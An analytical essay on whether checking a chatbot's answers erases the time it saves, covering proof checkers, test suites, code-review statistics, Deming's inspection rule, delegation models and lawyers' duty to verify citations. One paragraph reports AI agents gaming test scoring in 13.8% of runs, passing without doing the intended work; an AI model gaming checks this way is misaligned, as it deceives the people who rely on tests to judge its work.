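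A chatbot's user can sometimes ask for a witness too. If she asks "Is 8,633 prime?", the chatbot may just answer "no", but if she asks for the factors of 8,633, she can check the answer with one multiplication. For a claim about a document, the closest equivalent is an exact quotation with a page number. A link alone isn't a witness, because the page may not support the claim, as Evans found with the Japan table.

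### Proof checkers and test suites

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In October 2026 OpenAI released a set of mathematical manuscripts, some of which had proofs formalised in Lean. A reader of a formalised proof doesn't have to trust the model that wrote it or follow the argument, but she has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript, since Lean will accept a correct proof of a different theorem. Without a Lean proof, a mathematician has to go through the argument line by line, which can be slow but still usually takes less time than finding a proof of an open problem.

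People can also make answers easier to check by doing some work in advance. Wei points out that anyone with the answer key to a mathematics competition can mark a proposed answer at a glance. Similarly, a test suite checks software by running it on many inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. Running a good test suite takes little effort compared with reading unfamiliar code. The July 2026 port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, could be checked with the existing test suite because a port should do what the original did.

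However, someone has to write the tests first, which is worthwhile only if people use them many times. A one-off factual question, such as how many elevator operators there were in 1980, has no test suite. Tests can also be wrong. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on AI coding tools, cites OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a leading model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions in 59.4% of them. In another set of long programming tasks, AI agents exploited the scoring in 13.8% of runs, passing without doing the intended work. A check that the AI can see and aim to pass is weaker than one based on random choices it can't predict.

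### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks examples like sudoku and factoring mislead people about how easy checking is in general. NP contains only problems whose answers are quick to check, so the claim that checking is easier than solving in NP applies only to problems selected for easy checking. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. The task is easy, since a program that prints a single word will do, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

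Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, uses everyday purchases to argue that problems can be hard to spot. He predicts that if he researched one of the things he has bought in depth, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, it would usually turn out to have faults he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't see. He expects the same problem with outsourced software. If a contractor sends him a large piece of code for an app, he can't easily tell whether it does what he wants or has security holes. He could state his requirements formally enough for a computer to check them, but he thinks this would take at least as much work as writing the code. He wrote the essay to explain why he doubts that people can safely hand AI safety research to AI systems, as Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher,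 had proposed.

Critics have answered the stopping problem by pointing out that nobody needs a method that works for every program. A customer who asks for a program that stops and gets one she can't follow can ask for a simpler one. A chatbot's user can do the same with an answer she can't check. This works when a checkable answer exists. It works less well for a question like how a new diet affects people over a lifetime, where Wei notes that proposing an answer takes a moment but testing it takes years.

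A commenter on Wentworth's essay gave a different reply to the refrigerator example, writing that a refrigerator's hidden flaws matter to the argument only if making a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. This is also the right comparison for premise 3, which concerns how much work checking takes compared with doing without the chatbot. The comparison applies to the diet too, because someone who thought of it herself would need the same years of testing before she could rely on it.

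Software supports Wentworth's argument better than household goods do. Another commenter observed that a programmer who writes her own code can stick to techniques she understands, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever the author chose. A third said that when a colleague at work takes over one step in the middle of his project, he would often rather have done it himself, because he loses track of what is going on. When the colleague builds a whole feature, the commenter can review and approve it much faster than he could have built it. But he can't learn from the review whether it was the right feature to build.

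Wentworth's argument undermines the way people measure *v*. A check may take little effort because the answer is easy to test or because the check is shallow. A buyer who opens a refrigerator and feels cold air has checked that it cools, but not how much electricity it will use. Someone who makes a shallow check loses nothing if they would have missed the same problem when doing the work themselves. But people often notice problems while doing a task, as Evans did when he saw how much Kantar's figures jumped from month to month. A quick check of the finished product leaves out that chance to notice problems, so comparing the effort it takes with the effort of doing the whole task overstates the saving.

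### Checking that nothing is missing

Once somebody has found a flaw, confirming it is usually quick. A person who reports a security hole, for example, can prove it by breaking in. Confirming that no flaws remain is much harder, and the same difference applies when people check the sources in a chatbot's answer.

In *Is Deep Research deep?*, the economist John Quiggin (2025) describes using Deep Research for a book on population decline. He asked it, for example, whether theorists of the demographic transition, the shift from high to low birth and death rates, had expected populations to stabilize eventually. He has it supply the DOI or ISBN of each reference (the codes that identify articles and books) and looks each one up immediately. He then reads the abstract of an article, or reviews of a book, to confirm that the summary is reasonably accurate. He finds this much faster than searching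 Google Scholar.

Looking up a DOI takes seconds and shows that a source exists, but it catches fewer errors than it used to because newer models rarely invent references. Checking that the source supports the claim takes longer, depending on how thorough the check is. If a report has 30 references, looking up the DOIs at half a minute each takes 15 minutes, reading the abstracts at three minutes each takes an hour and a half, and reading the papers at an hour each takes 30 hours. One of Quiggin's readers objected that he was really researching abstracts and reviews, not articles and books. Another had tried a different research tool, which repeatedly cited references for statements they did not support and often couldn't have supported.

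Quiggin defends quoting papers from their abstracts because, he says, authors are responsible for what they claim there. He reads the whole paper only when he wants to criticise it or use its methods. That seems fair for a survey of what a literature argues, but it would not be enough for someone who needs a particular number to be right.

None of these checks shows whether the report has left out an important paper. To find out, the user has to search the literature herself, which is the task she gave the chatbot. McConnell and colleagues describe the same difficulty in a much simpler task, sorting a list. Anyone can check that 1,000 names are in alphabetical order by reading down the list once. But a program could drop a name and still produce an ordered list. The most efficient general way to check that the old and new lists contain the same names is to sort both and compare them, so a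 complete check includes the job the program was supposed to do. The paper's solution is to check the program instead. If it moves names only by swapping them in pairs, it can't lose any, and the swapping routine is short enough to verify by reading. A user who asks a chatbot to sort her list doesn't have this assurance, because a language model writes out the whole list again.

Occasionally a short proof does rule out everything that might be missing. The largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462 is 21. Dividing by 21 gives 51 and 22, which confirms that it divides both, but perhaps a larger number does too. An extended version of Euclid's ancient method for this problem also returns the equation

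21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071

Because 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071, any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 must also divide 21, so their greatest common divisor can't be larger than 21. No such short calculation can show that a literature search has missed nothing. The best quick check is for the user to compare the report with what she already knows. If she can name ten relevant papers and the report includes nine of them, it may have found about 90% of the literature. The true share is probably lower, since the papers she knows are likely to be the famous ones, which are also the easiest to find.

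Her own search would have gaps as well. Quiggin values Deep Research partly because a search on Google Scholar can miss whole strands of a literature that don't use his search terms. Holding the chatbot to a standard of completeness that the user's own search wouldn't meet makes premise 3 look stronger than it is. The premise does hold when the user needs to know that nothing is missing, as when a lawyer must be sure that no later ruling has overturned a case.

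### What happens to checking when code is cheap to write

Software companies have the best data on checking at scale, because programmers normally review one another's work and keep a record of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the most famous experiment on the subject in early 2025. It gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks in large, established projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Bhati recounts that the programmers expected AI to make them faster, but they took 19% longer with it.

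The result fits premise 3 but doesn't test it directly, because the 19% refers to the whole task, not just the time spent checking. The result also comes from old tools, used by people who could do the work quickly without them. In an early 2026 update, METR reported signs that newer tools were speeding programmers up, but warned that its data had become unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

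Bhati cites a later study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. With AI agents that work on their own, saved changes to code rose by 180%, projects by 50%, and released versions by only 30%. Bhati calls the extra work of review and testing a "verification tax". Checking is probably one reason for the gap between saved changes and releases, though not necessarily the main one. Programmers also have to decide what to build, and many small changes may never have been worth releasing.

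*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company that ordered its programmers to double their output with AI. AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, the proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

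For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 afterwards. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and approvals without any comment roughly doubled. The company didn't review faster to keep up. The pull requests written by AI were larger than the others and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

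These figures are evidence against a literal reading of premise 3. If reviewing a change had taken as much effort as writing one, the programmers could hardly have reviewed more than twice as many as before, even at a lower standard. But the figures also show that the effort saved on each change can be lost when the number of changes triples. The company's records can't show how much of the gain would have remained if people had reviewed everything as thoroughly as they used to.

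Other studies show a similar but less dramatic pattern. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 responses, 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a few very prolific people rather than a general habit of accepting AI code without review.

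Using AI to review code may not relieve the pressure. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), programmers reported that AI reviews helped with quality and speed, but those who used them had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. Programmers who were already struggling may have been the most eager to try AI review, which would hide some of its benefit. The company StrongDM goes further and tells its coding agents that humans must not review the code.

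### When checking becomes most of the cost

Suppose a job takes a user ten hours by hand, and checking an AI's version takes her two. If she spends an hour getting that version, she saves seven hours. If a better model cuts that hour to a minute, she saves almost eight. After that, a faster model can save her at most another minute, and any larger saving has to come from checking faster or checking less.

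In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base a theory of the whole economy on the difference between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the results. They expect the cost of automation to keep falling as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, and the cost of verification to fall much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. They call the growing distance between what AI can do and what people can afford to verify the "measurability gap".

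| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

This is a theoretical model, and its central assumption is open to question. Certifying algorithms and Lean show that checking can become much easier when answers come in the right form. Catalini and colleagues accept that people can expand their capacity to verify, and recommend investing in it, but they warn against relying on AI to check AI because both may have the same blind spots. Today's AI models do make correlated errors, which supports their warning.

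Catalini and colleagues also argue that people first adopted AI widely in areas where they can verify the output in seconds, such as images, short pieces of code and chat. Chat users can tell that quickly whether a reply is clear and on topic, but not whether 21,982 people worked as elevator operators in 1980. Much of what people ask chatbots belongs in the runaway risk zone, where getting an answer takes almost no effort and checking it takes as much as premise 3 claims. According to the checking argument, nobody would gain from using a chatbot there. Catalini and colleagues predict that people will use AI there anyway, without checking, because each user gains from the easily produced output and others bear much of the risk.

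## How often an answer is worth checking

Contrary to premise 2 of the checking argument, the user doesn't have to check every answer just because some are wrong and nothing marks them. A printed bus timetable has unmarked errors too, but hardly anyone phones the bus company before each trip. The errors are rare, missing a bus means waiting a few minutes, and over a year the calls would take longer than the waiting.

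To work out when a check pays, let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss if the user misses the error, and *r* the cost of correcting it if she finds it. A check costs *v*, as before, and if there is an error, it finds it with probability *d*. An unchecked answer costs her *pL* on average. A checked one costs

*v* + *p*[*dr* + (1 − *d*)*L*]

because she always pays for the check, and when the answer is wrong she either finds the error and corrects it or misses it and bears the loss. Checking is therefore cheaper when

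*p* · *d* · (*L* − *r*) > *v*

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. OpenAI's advice to "check important info" accounts for *L* but leaves the user to guess the rest. The rule omits false alarms, in which a faulty check leads her to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### A table of fifty figures

Suppose an analyst needs a table of 50 figures. Finding each one by hand takes her 10 minutes, or 500 minutes in all. She loses 100 minutes later for each wrong figure she misses, and correcting one she catches takes 10 minutes. For now, assume that her own work and her checks are perfect and that asking the chatbot takes no time.

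If the chatbot gets 15% of the figures wrong, the table will contain 7.5 errors on average. She would lose 750 minutes by leaving them in, so she would do better to work by hand. But if she can check each figure in 2 minutes, perhaps because the chatbot has quoted the passage it came from, the 50 checks will take 100 minutes and the corrections 75. The total of 175 minutes is about a third of the time she would need without the chatbot.

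| Chatbot's error rate | All figures found by hand | Chatbot, with a 2-minute check of each figure | Chatbot, with no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 500 minutes | 175 minutes | 750 minutes |
| 9% | 500 minutes | 145 minutes | 450 minutes |
| 1% | 500 minutes | 105 minutes | 50 minutes |

If she can check a figure only by finding it again, the checks take 500 minutes. They give her the right figures, so she has nothing further to correct, but she has saved no time. In this case, with a 15% error rate, having to check the answers removes the value of the tool.

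At a 1% error rate, the argument fails even if checks are this slow. The table contains half an error on average, and leaving it in loses 50 minutes, less than half the time it would take to check every figure at 2 minutes each and correct any errors. The break-even error rate is 2/90, or 2.2%, for a 2-minute check, and 10% for a 10-minute check that also supplies the right figure. Below these rates, premise 2 is false for this analyst, even though nothing marks the errors.

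The time saved by checking depends on how many errors the check finds. If the 2-minute check finds only half of them, checking everything at the 15% error rate takes about 513 minutes instead of 175. Once she has the chatbot's table, she should still check it, because leaving it unchecked would lose her 750 minutes. But working by hand from the start would have been slightly faster. The rule covers only whether to check an answer she already has, so deciding whether to ask for one requires a separate comparison.

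### Whether the number of mistakes matters

Evans dismissed an improvement from 85% to 91% accuracy because he can't trust a table with any mistakes in it. If each check takes 2 minutes, that improvement saves the analyst 30 minutes. If she can only check a figure by finding it again, she should work by hand at a 15% error rate, which takes 500 minutes. At 9% she should accept the whole table unchecked, which loses her 450 minutes on average. That second gain is fragile, since it disappears if a missed error takes up more than 111 minutes. Evans's claim is therefore nearly true of small improvements when checks are slow and errors are serious, but not of error rates in general.

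In a 2025 column, Evans quoted a presenter in an OpenAI demonstration who said the system "got 98% of the numbers right", and asked whether that was good or a deal-killer. For the analyst with 2-minute checks, 98% is close to the break-even point between checking and not checking. Her table would take 100 minutes unchecked and 110 checked, both far less than 500. Evans also mentioned an Anthropic product for financial services with 83% accuracy on complex modelling tasks. At that rate, her table would take 850 minutes unchecked and 185 checked.

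Evans suggested judging uses of AI by their "leverage", meaning how much work a person gets for the effort of verifying it. In the analyst's case, the 2-minute check has a leverage of five and finding the figure again has a leverage of one. Leverage is a good measure for answers that need a check, but it doesn't show which answers need one, because it leaves out the error rate and the size of the loss from an error.

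His best defence is that losses don't always add up figure by figure. A client who finds one wrong number may throw out the whole table. If errors are independent, the chance that a table of 50 figures contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

The chance that a table contains at least one error is 99.97% at a 15% error rate and 99.1% at 9%. Both versions of the model would almost always produce a table that is worthless to this client, so for this client Evans is right about his own example. Even at a 1% error rate, 39% of tables would contain an error. For 95% of tables to be free of errors, the rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

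When one error spoils the whole table, the rule for single answers no longer works. Checking one figure at the 15% rate achieves almost nothing, because the other 49 will almost certainly include an error. The analyst has to weigh the time needed to check the whole table against the chance that it is spoiled. At a 1% error rate, checking everything at 2 minutes a figure takes 105 minutes, which is worthwhile if a spoiled table would lose her more than 266 minutes, or about four and a half hours. At 0.1%, it is worthwhile only if a spoiled table would lose her more than 34 hours. So once the number of errors is low enough, it matters even to a client who tolerates none. Evans's defence also depends on checks being slow, since an analyst with quick, reliable checks can still produce a clean table in 175 minutes from a chatbot that gets 15% of the figures wrong.

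### Checking everything, nothing or a sample

In his book *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming gave factories a rule for deciding whether to inspect the parts they buy. Let *k*₁ be the cost of inspecting one part and *k*₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. As SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains, a factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of bad parts is above *k*₁/*k*₂, and none if it is below. Deming's rule is the checking rule with a perfect check (*d* = 1) and *k*₂ in place of *L* − *r*.

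One of Deming's examples is a company that made televisions. Testing a circuit cost $0.30, and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so the break-even point was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, but the company tested every one. With 60 circuits in each set, it wasted nearly $18 per television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even point was one error in two thousand transactions. The actual rate was twice that, one in a thousand, so the store should have checked them all.

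Under Deming's assumptions, the analyst does best by checking either every item or none, because each item presents the same choice. At a 15% error rate, skipping a 2-minute check loses her a net 11.5 minutes on average, so she should check every item. At 1%, a check takes 1.1 minutes more than it saves on average, so she should check none.

Deming also assumed that the factory tests each finished product and that a bad part always makes it fail, so every bad part shows up as a repair bill. But a report with a wrong figure reads as well as any other, and the analyst may never learn why a decision based on it went badly. If she estimates *p* and *L* from the errors she has learned of, she will probably underestimate both and check too little.

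The rule also requires a steady error rate. Papadakis, an inspection specialist who analysed several manufacturing cases, called it a critical assumption that the factory monitors the process continuously and that no batches come from a period when it was out of control. Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything, but in several of Papadakis's cases full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

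A chatbot's error rate can vary from one table to the next. If it takes a whole column from a bad source, the errors cluster, so an analyst who checks one figure learns something about the others. Checking a sample then works better than checking everything or nothing. Suppose the chatbot gets 1% of the figures wrong in four tables out of five and 30% wrong in the fifth, and the analyst can't tell which kind she has. Checking nothing takes up 340 minutes of her time per table on average, and checking everything takes up 134. If she checks ten figures and goes on to the other forty only when she finds an error, the average falls to about 108. She finds an error in 97% of the bad tables and can stop after ten checks in about 90% of the good ones.

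According to SPC for Excel, a factory that doesn't need to inspect a supplier's goods should still sample them to make sure the supplier's process remains stable. Someone who has stopped checking a chatbot's answers should also keep sampling them, since an update can raise the error rate, as the October update to free ChatGPT did.

Establishing that the error rate is low takes a lot of checking. To be 95% sure that it is below the 2.2% break-even point, the analyst would have to check about 134 figures in a row without finding an error, which would take about four and a half hours. Someone who makes such tables every week can spread this over a few months, but someone with a single question has to rely on published error rates for questions that may be unlike hers.

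Deming's rule applies within a group of similar items, so a user who can sort her answers by risk or importance can check all of one group and none of another. If 49 of the 50 figures are background and one will decide an investment, the rule can require her to check that one even if its error rate is only 0.1%, and none of the others even if theirs is 1%.

### Errors in work done by hand

Now suppose the analyst also makes mistakes, and gets 5% of the figures wrong when she works by hand. After 500 minutes of work, her table has 2.5 errors on average, which lose her another 250 minutes. The total is 750 minutes, the same as for using the chatbot's table unchecked at a 15% error rate.

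The checking argument also fails in the one case where it had succeeded, once her own errors are counted. Suppose again that she can check a figure only by finding it herself. If her errors are independent of the chatbot's, and two wrong numbers rarely match, the two will disagree on about 9.6 of the 50 figures. If she spends another 10 minutes on each of these and always settles it correctly, the job takes about 596 minutes, over two and a half hours less than working alone. At the chatbot's 15% error rate, the argument succeeds only if hers is below about 1.6%. Above that, the chatbot is worth having as a second opinion, even though every check takes as long as the original work.

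Checks can also be wrong. Voss compared a language model's counts from a server log with those of a short script. They disagreed twice, and the model was right both times, so trusting the script would have replaced two right answers with wrong ones. The script had named one address as the source of the most failed logins when two were tied, and it had missed a username that began with a space. This is one person's anecdote about a small log extract, but it is a real example of the false alarms that the checking rule leaves out.

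Evans accepts that the junior lawyers AI might replace make mistakes, but says they don't invent citations. The kind of error matters because it affects *d* and *L*. A supervisor who knows where her juniors usually make mistakes can check those places first.

### Workers who check less than their employers want

The analyst bears all the consequences of her errors, but an employee usually doesn't, so it can be rational for an employee to check less than her employer would like. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this situation mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker decides how often to delegate a job to an AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the job herself. She finds more errors if she puts in more effort, but with diminishing returns. Workers differ in how much effort they need to do the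 job by hand and in how many errors they find for a given amount of checking.

In the main example, the worker does the job correctly 75% of the time and the AI 65% of the time. To the worker, a success is worth 8 and a failure −6, a difference of 14. To the employer, a success is worth 14 and a failure −12, a difference of 26. The employer counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a cost, and the AI's work is free.

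Suppose doing the job by hand takes a worker 2 units of effort. If she delegates it and doesn't check, she saves the 2 units but loses 1.4 on average from the lower success rate (14 × 0.10), a net gain of 0.6. Her employer loses 2.6 from the lower success rate (26 × 0.10) and gets back only 0.6 from her saved effort.

| | Chance of success | Worker's gain over manual work | Employer's gain over manual work |
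|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Unchecked delegation | 65% | 0.6 | −2.0 |
| Checked delegation, by a worker who finds 59% of the AI's errors | 80% | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Checked delegation is best for both, but only for a worker who is good at checking. Her decision follows the same rule as the analyst's. The AI is wrong 35% of the time. Finding an error is worth 10.5 to her, because a success is worth 14 more than a failure and her second attempt succeeds 75% of the time, and redoing the job costs her 2. A check is therefore worth making if

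0.35 × *d* × (10.5 − 2) > *v*

A check that takes one unit of effort is worth it to her only if it finds more than 34% of the AI's errors. Once she has delegated the job, her employer would want her to make the same check if it found more than 5%, because the employer has more to lose from errors and counts less of the effort. Checks that find between 5% and 34% of the errors are therefore worth it to the employer but not to her, even if she is careful and judges the AI correctly.

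Each worker does all the jobs by hand, delegates them all unchecked, or delegates them all and checks. She doesn't mix manual work with delegation because if delegating one job is better for her than doing it by hand, so is delegating the next. Deming's factory doesn't inspect half its parts for the same reason. A small difference between workers can therefore lead to a large difference in what they do. Suppose two workers are both poor at checking, and one needs 1.39 units of effort to do a job by hand while the other needs 1.41. The first does every job herself. The second delegates every job unchecked, because the effort she saves is slightly more than the 1.4 she loses from extra failures. The two are almost equally well off, but the first succeeds 75% of the time and the second 65%.

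People are unlikely to switch this cleanly. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that grows with the amount of delegation, some workers delegated only part of their work. The switch was also less sharp when jobs varied in difficulty. In both versions, some workers still delegated in ways that harmed the employer.

Because of the jumps, improving the AI can lower success rates. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the worker's loss from the extra failures of unchecked delegation falls from 1.4 to 0.7. Poor checkers who need between 0.7 and 1.4 units of effort to do the job by hand now delegate it unchecked instead, and their success rate drops from 75% to 70%. Those who were already delegating unchecked go from 65% to 70%, so the overall effect depends on how many workers there are of each kind.

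Getting better at checking can have the same effect. A worker who needs 1.25 units for the job switches from manual work to checked delegation once her best check finds about 22% of the AI's errors. Delegation is then just worthwhile for her, but the success rate falls from 75% to 71% before recovering as her checking improves further.

Employers can respond by paying for checks as well as results. If the employer adds a reward of 0.2 for each unit of checking effort, the check in the earlier example has to find only 27% of the errors, instead of 34%, to be worth making. This works only if the employer can see real effort, and a record that someone opened a source or approved a change doesn't show how carefully they read it.

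Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible. In their example, unchecked delegation does harm because the AI is less accurate than the worker. On tasks where the AI is more accurate than she is, unchecked delegation raises the success rate. The employer still wants more checking than she does, but no longer has a reason to prefer that she work by hand.

The model's one application to real data shows how low human accuracy can be. Clinicians diagnosed a set of chest X-rays with and without an AI's help. In 38 cases, one clinician working alone matched the experts on all 14 possible conditions 17 times, compared with 14 times for the AI alone and 15 for the clinician with the AI's help. In the model's terms, the clinician's checks found only about 9% of the AI's errors. A difference of two or three cases could easily be chance, and the analysis favours the clinician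 because it left out cases in which the AI matched the experts and the clinician didn't. Huang and colleagues present it as an illustration of how to fit the model to data, not as a test of the model. Still, the clinician working alone was wrong more than half the time by this strict measure, so anyone who refused to use a source with that error rate would have had to refuse the clinician too.

Sometimes a business checks the answers before its customers see them. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, modelled a market in which AI agents buy answers from the makers of language models and resell them. Customers can't observe how much effort an agent puts into checking, but a customer who gets a hallucinated answer leaves for good. An agent checks only if it values future business, and it checks more when more of its customers have a lot to lose from errors, as in law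 or medicine. In their numerical example, an ordinary customer gains 1 from a right answer and loses 1.5 from a wrong one, while a high-stakes customer gains 3 or loses 10. Once high-stakes customers make up about a quarter of the market, agents also switch from a cheap model that is wrong 20% of the time to a more expensive one that is wrong 13% of the time.

This arrangement depends on customers noticing when an answer is wrong. Users of an entertainment app may not care, and a patient or a client may not find out for years. If premise 1 is true and nothing marks the errors, a customer who gets a wrong answer has no reason to leave, and the seller has little reason to check.

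## Lawyers and others who are obliged to check

A lawyer who files a written argument in court can't skip a check just because the answer is probably right. She has to stand by every statement she files, so premise 2 binds her as a duty, even when an error is too unlikely to justify the time. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, bases his version of the checking argument on this duty. Austin (2026), in a post also called *The Verification-Value Paradox*, gives his formula:

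net value of AI = efficiency gains − verification costs

This is the same as the saving *c* − (*a* + *v*), where *c* − *a* is the efficiency gain. The formula alone doesn't show that the saving is small, so Yuvaraj's conclusion that the net value is "often negligible" also depends on the claim that the burden of verification rises with the efficiency gain.

*Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (Yuvaraj, 2025), a summary for general readers, argues that lawyers must "exhaustively verify" whatever a model produces, because AI models don't understand whether a statement is true and lawyers answer for the accuracy of their work. The models are also opaque, so a lawyer can't see how they got from the question to the answer. The more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes harm their clients, which makes checking more important. *The paradox of the value of verification*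 (Ramirez, 2025) adds that harder tasks, such as analysing a complex contract, need more checking, and that opacity can make the checking more complex than the task itself.

Yuvaraj calls his claim a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review, the work that sellers of AI tools advertise most. He accepts that the technology is useful in some contexts. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2026), the burden of checking depends on the stakes, and is light for minor tasks and heavy for core legal work.

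However, a greater need to check doesn't always cancel the gain. If checking takes 40% as long as doing the work, a ten-hour memo takes four hours to check, which saves six, and a hundred-hour project takes forty, which saves sixty. The net value becomes negligible only if checking takes nearly as long as the work, which is premise 3. Opacity also matters less in a court filing than in most documents, because a lawyer has to support her claims about the law with statutes or earlier rulings, and she can look these up without knowing how the model found them.

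### The dispute on Slaw

The Canadian legal magazine Slaw published a critique with five objections to Yuvaraj's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*. A commenter who has practised law for more than thirty years answered all five.

The critic says that checking is already a lawyer's job. Lawyers check juniors' memos, expert reports and partners' drafts, and a decent first draft saves them time because editing is faster than writing. The commenter replies that lawyers rarely start from a blank page and that checking becomes a burden when the material is invented.

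The critic could make a stronger argument by citing court rules, which oblige lawyers to check. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) reports an October 2026 ruling by a federal judge in Brooklyn on a lawyer who cited a nonexistent case in *Mercante v. Tarzia*. The judge held that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on. But that duty applies however a lawyer finds a case, so reading it isn't extra work created by using AI.

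Suppose a lawyer needs ten cases, and each takes 20 minutes to find and 30 to read. Doing this by hand takes 500 minutes. If a chatbot lists ten cases and two don't support her argument, she spends 300 minutes reading all ten and 100 finding and reading two replacements. She saves 100 minutes, less the time it takes to ask. If four of the ten don't support her argument, the saving disappears. This assumes that useless cases take as long to read as useful ones, and that she doesn't need to search for cases the chatbot missed.

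The critic is right that Yuvaraj has no timings to show whether editing is faster than drafting. The critic's own evidence is also thin, and lawyers' anecdotes conflict. A commenter on a second Slaw column, *The Real Problem in Hallucination Cases Is Not the Failure to Verify*, wrote that prompting, checking and fixing AI drafts of court submissions took her far longer than writing them herself.

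Experiments give the critic some support. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) cites a 2024 randomised trial by Choi and colleagues as evidence that AI can make lawyers more productive when they use it judiciously and under supervision. Law students did four tasks with or without GPT-4. They worked faster with it, but quality improved only slightly. The recorded times included any checking the students chose to do, but with no client or court to answer to, the students may have checked less than a practising lawyer would.

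*CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of AI research on Canadian case law, suggests the opposite. Its makers expected experts to check the AI's results faster than they had done the original research, but checking took longer, averaging over an hour per question. However, the experts were checking three different methods' output for each question, which is a little over twenty minutes per method if split evenly, and a lawyer would normally check only one. The paper also notes that this was not a controlled experiment, so it shows that checking legal research is slow but doesn't establish that it is slower than doing the research.

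Sellers' estimates of the saving can leave out checking, and Yuvaraj rightly objects to this kind of accounting. *Parthenon Law* (2026), which presents an AI system for legal work, compares a cost of $0.81 per matter with an estimated $4,399 for human lawyers. The $0.81 covers only the model's computing. The system is meant to produce drafts for a supervising lawyer to review, and at the paper's rate of $349 an hour, three hours of review would add more than $1,000. The saving could still be large, but nobody has timed the review.

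### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

The critic's second objection is that Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases from a chatbot take longer to verify than cases from other sources. The critic adds that many litigators already rely on summaries or recycled arguments without reading the cases. The commenter has never seen litigators do this and thinks the extra burden is obvious, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist. She can stop looking for a real case once she finds it, but if a search fails, she may only have looked in the wrong place.

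How long this takes depends on her tools. In *Dec v. Mullin* (March 2026), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with a lawyer who had cited two nonexistent cases. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations* (2026), the court said that legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis make citations easier to verify than ever. With a full citation and a good database, a lawyer can expose most invented cases quickly. Someone without a subscription, or with a citation to an obscure unpublished ruling, may have to search for much longer.

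Real cases that don't support the claim are harder to catch than invented ones. The second Slaw column, by a self-described heavy user of AI, finds that specialist legal tools link to real cases but often misstate what those cases decided. Yuvaraj raised the same problem on a podcast, Future Ready Lawyer's *The Verification-Value Paradox*. *Is this Citation on Point?* concludes that lawyers may miss such errors if they check only whether a case exists or accept a model's explanation of why it fits. Tools that reliably separate easy citations from difficult ones could still reduce the time lawyers spend on review.

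The critic's third objection is that lawyers shouldn't judge AI by general chatbots when specialist tools exist. The commenter answers that many lawyers use general chatbots anyway, and that Yuvaraj also found problems with specialist tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. Those tools searched legal databases before answering, so access to real cases had not eliminated hallucinations. The products have since changed, so these rates don't establish how today's tools perform.

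The fourth objection is that humans make mistakes too. The commenter rejects the comparison with AI hallucinations because a lawyer using traditional methods would at least find real cases. That is true, but an invented case is also one of the easiest errors to detect with a database. Schwarcz and colleagues compared the rates directly in a 2025 follow-up to the student trial, and the type of tool did matter. Students using Vincent AI, a legal research tool, produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI, while OpenAI's general model o1-preview introduced some.

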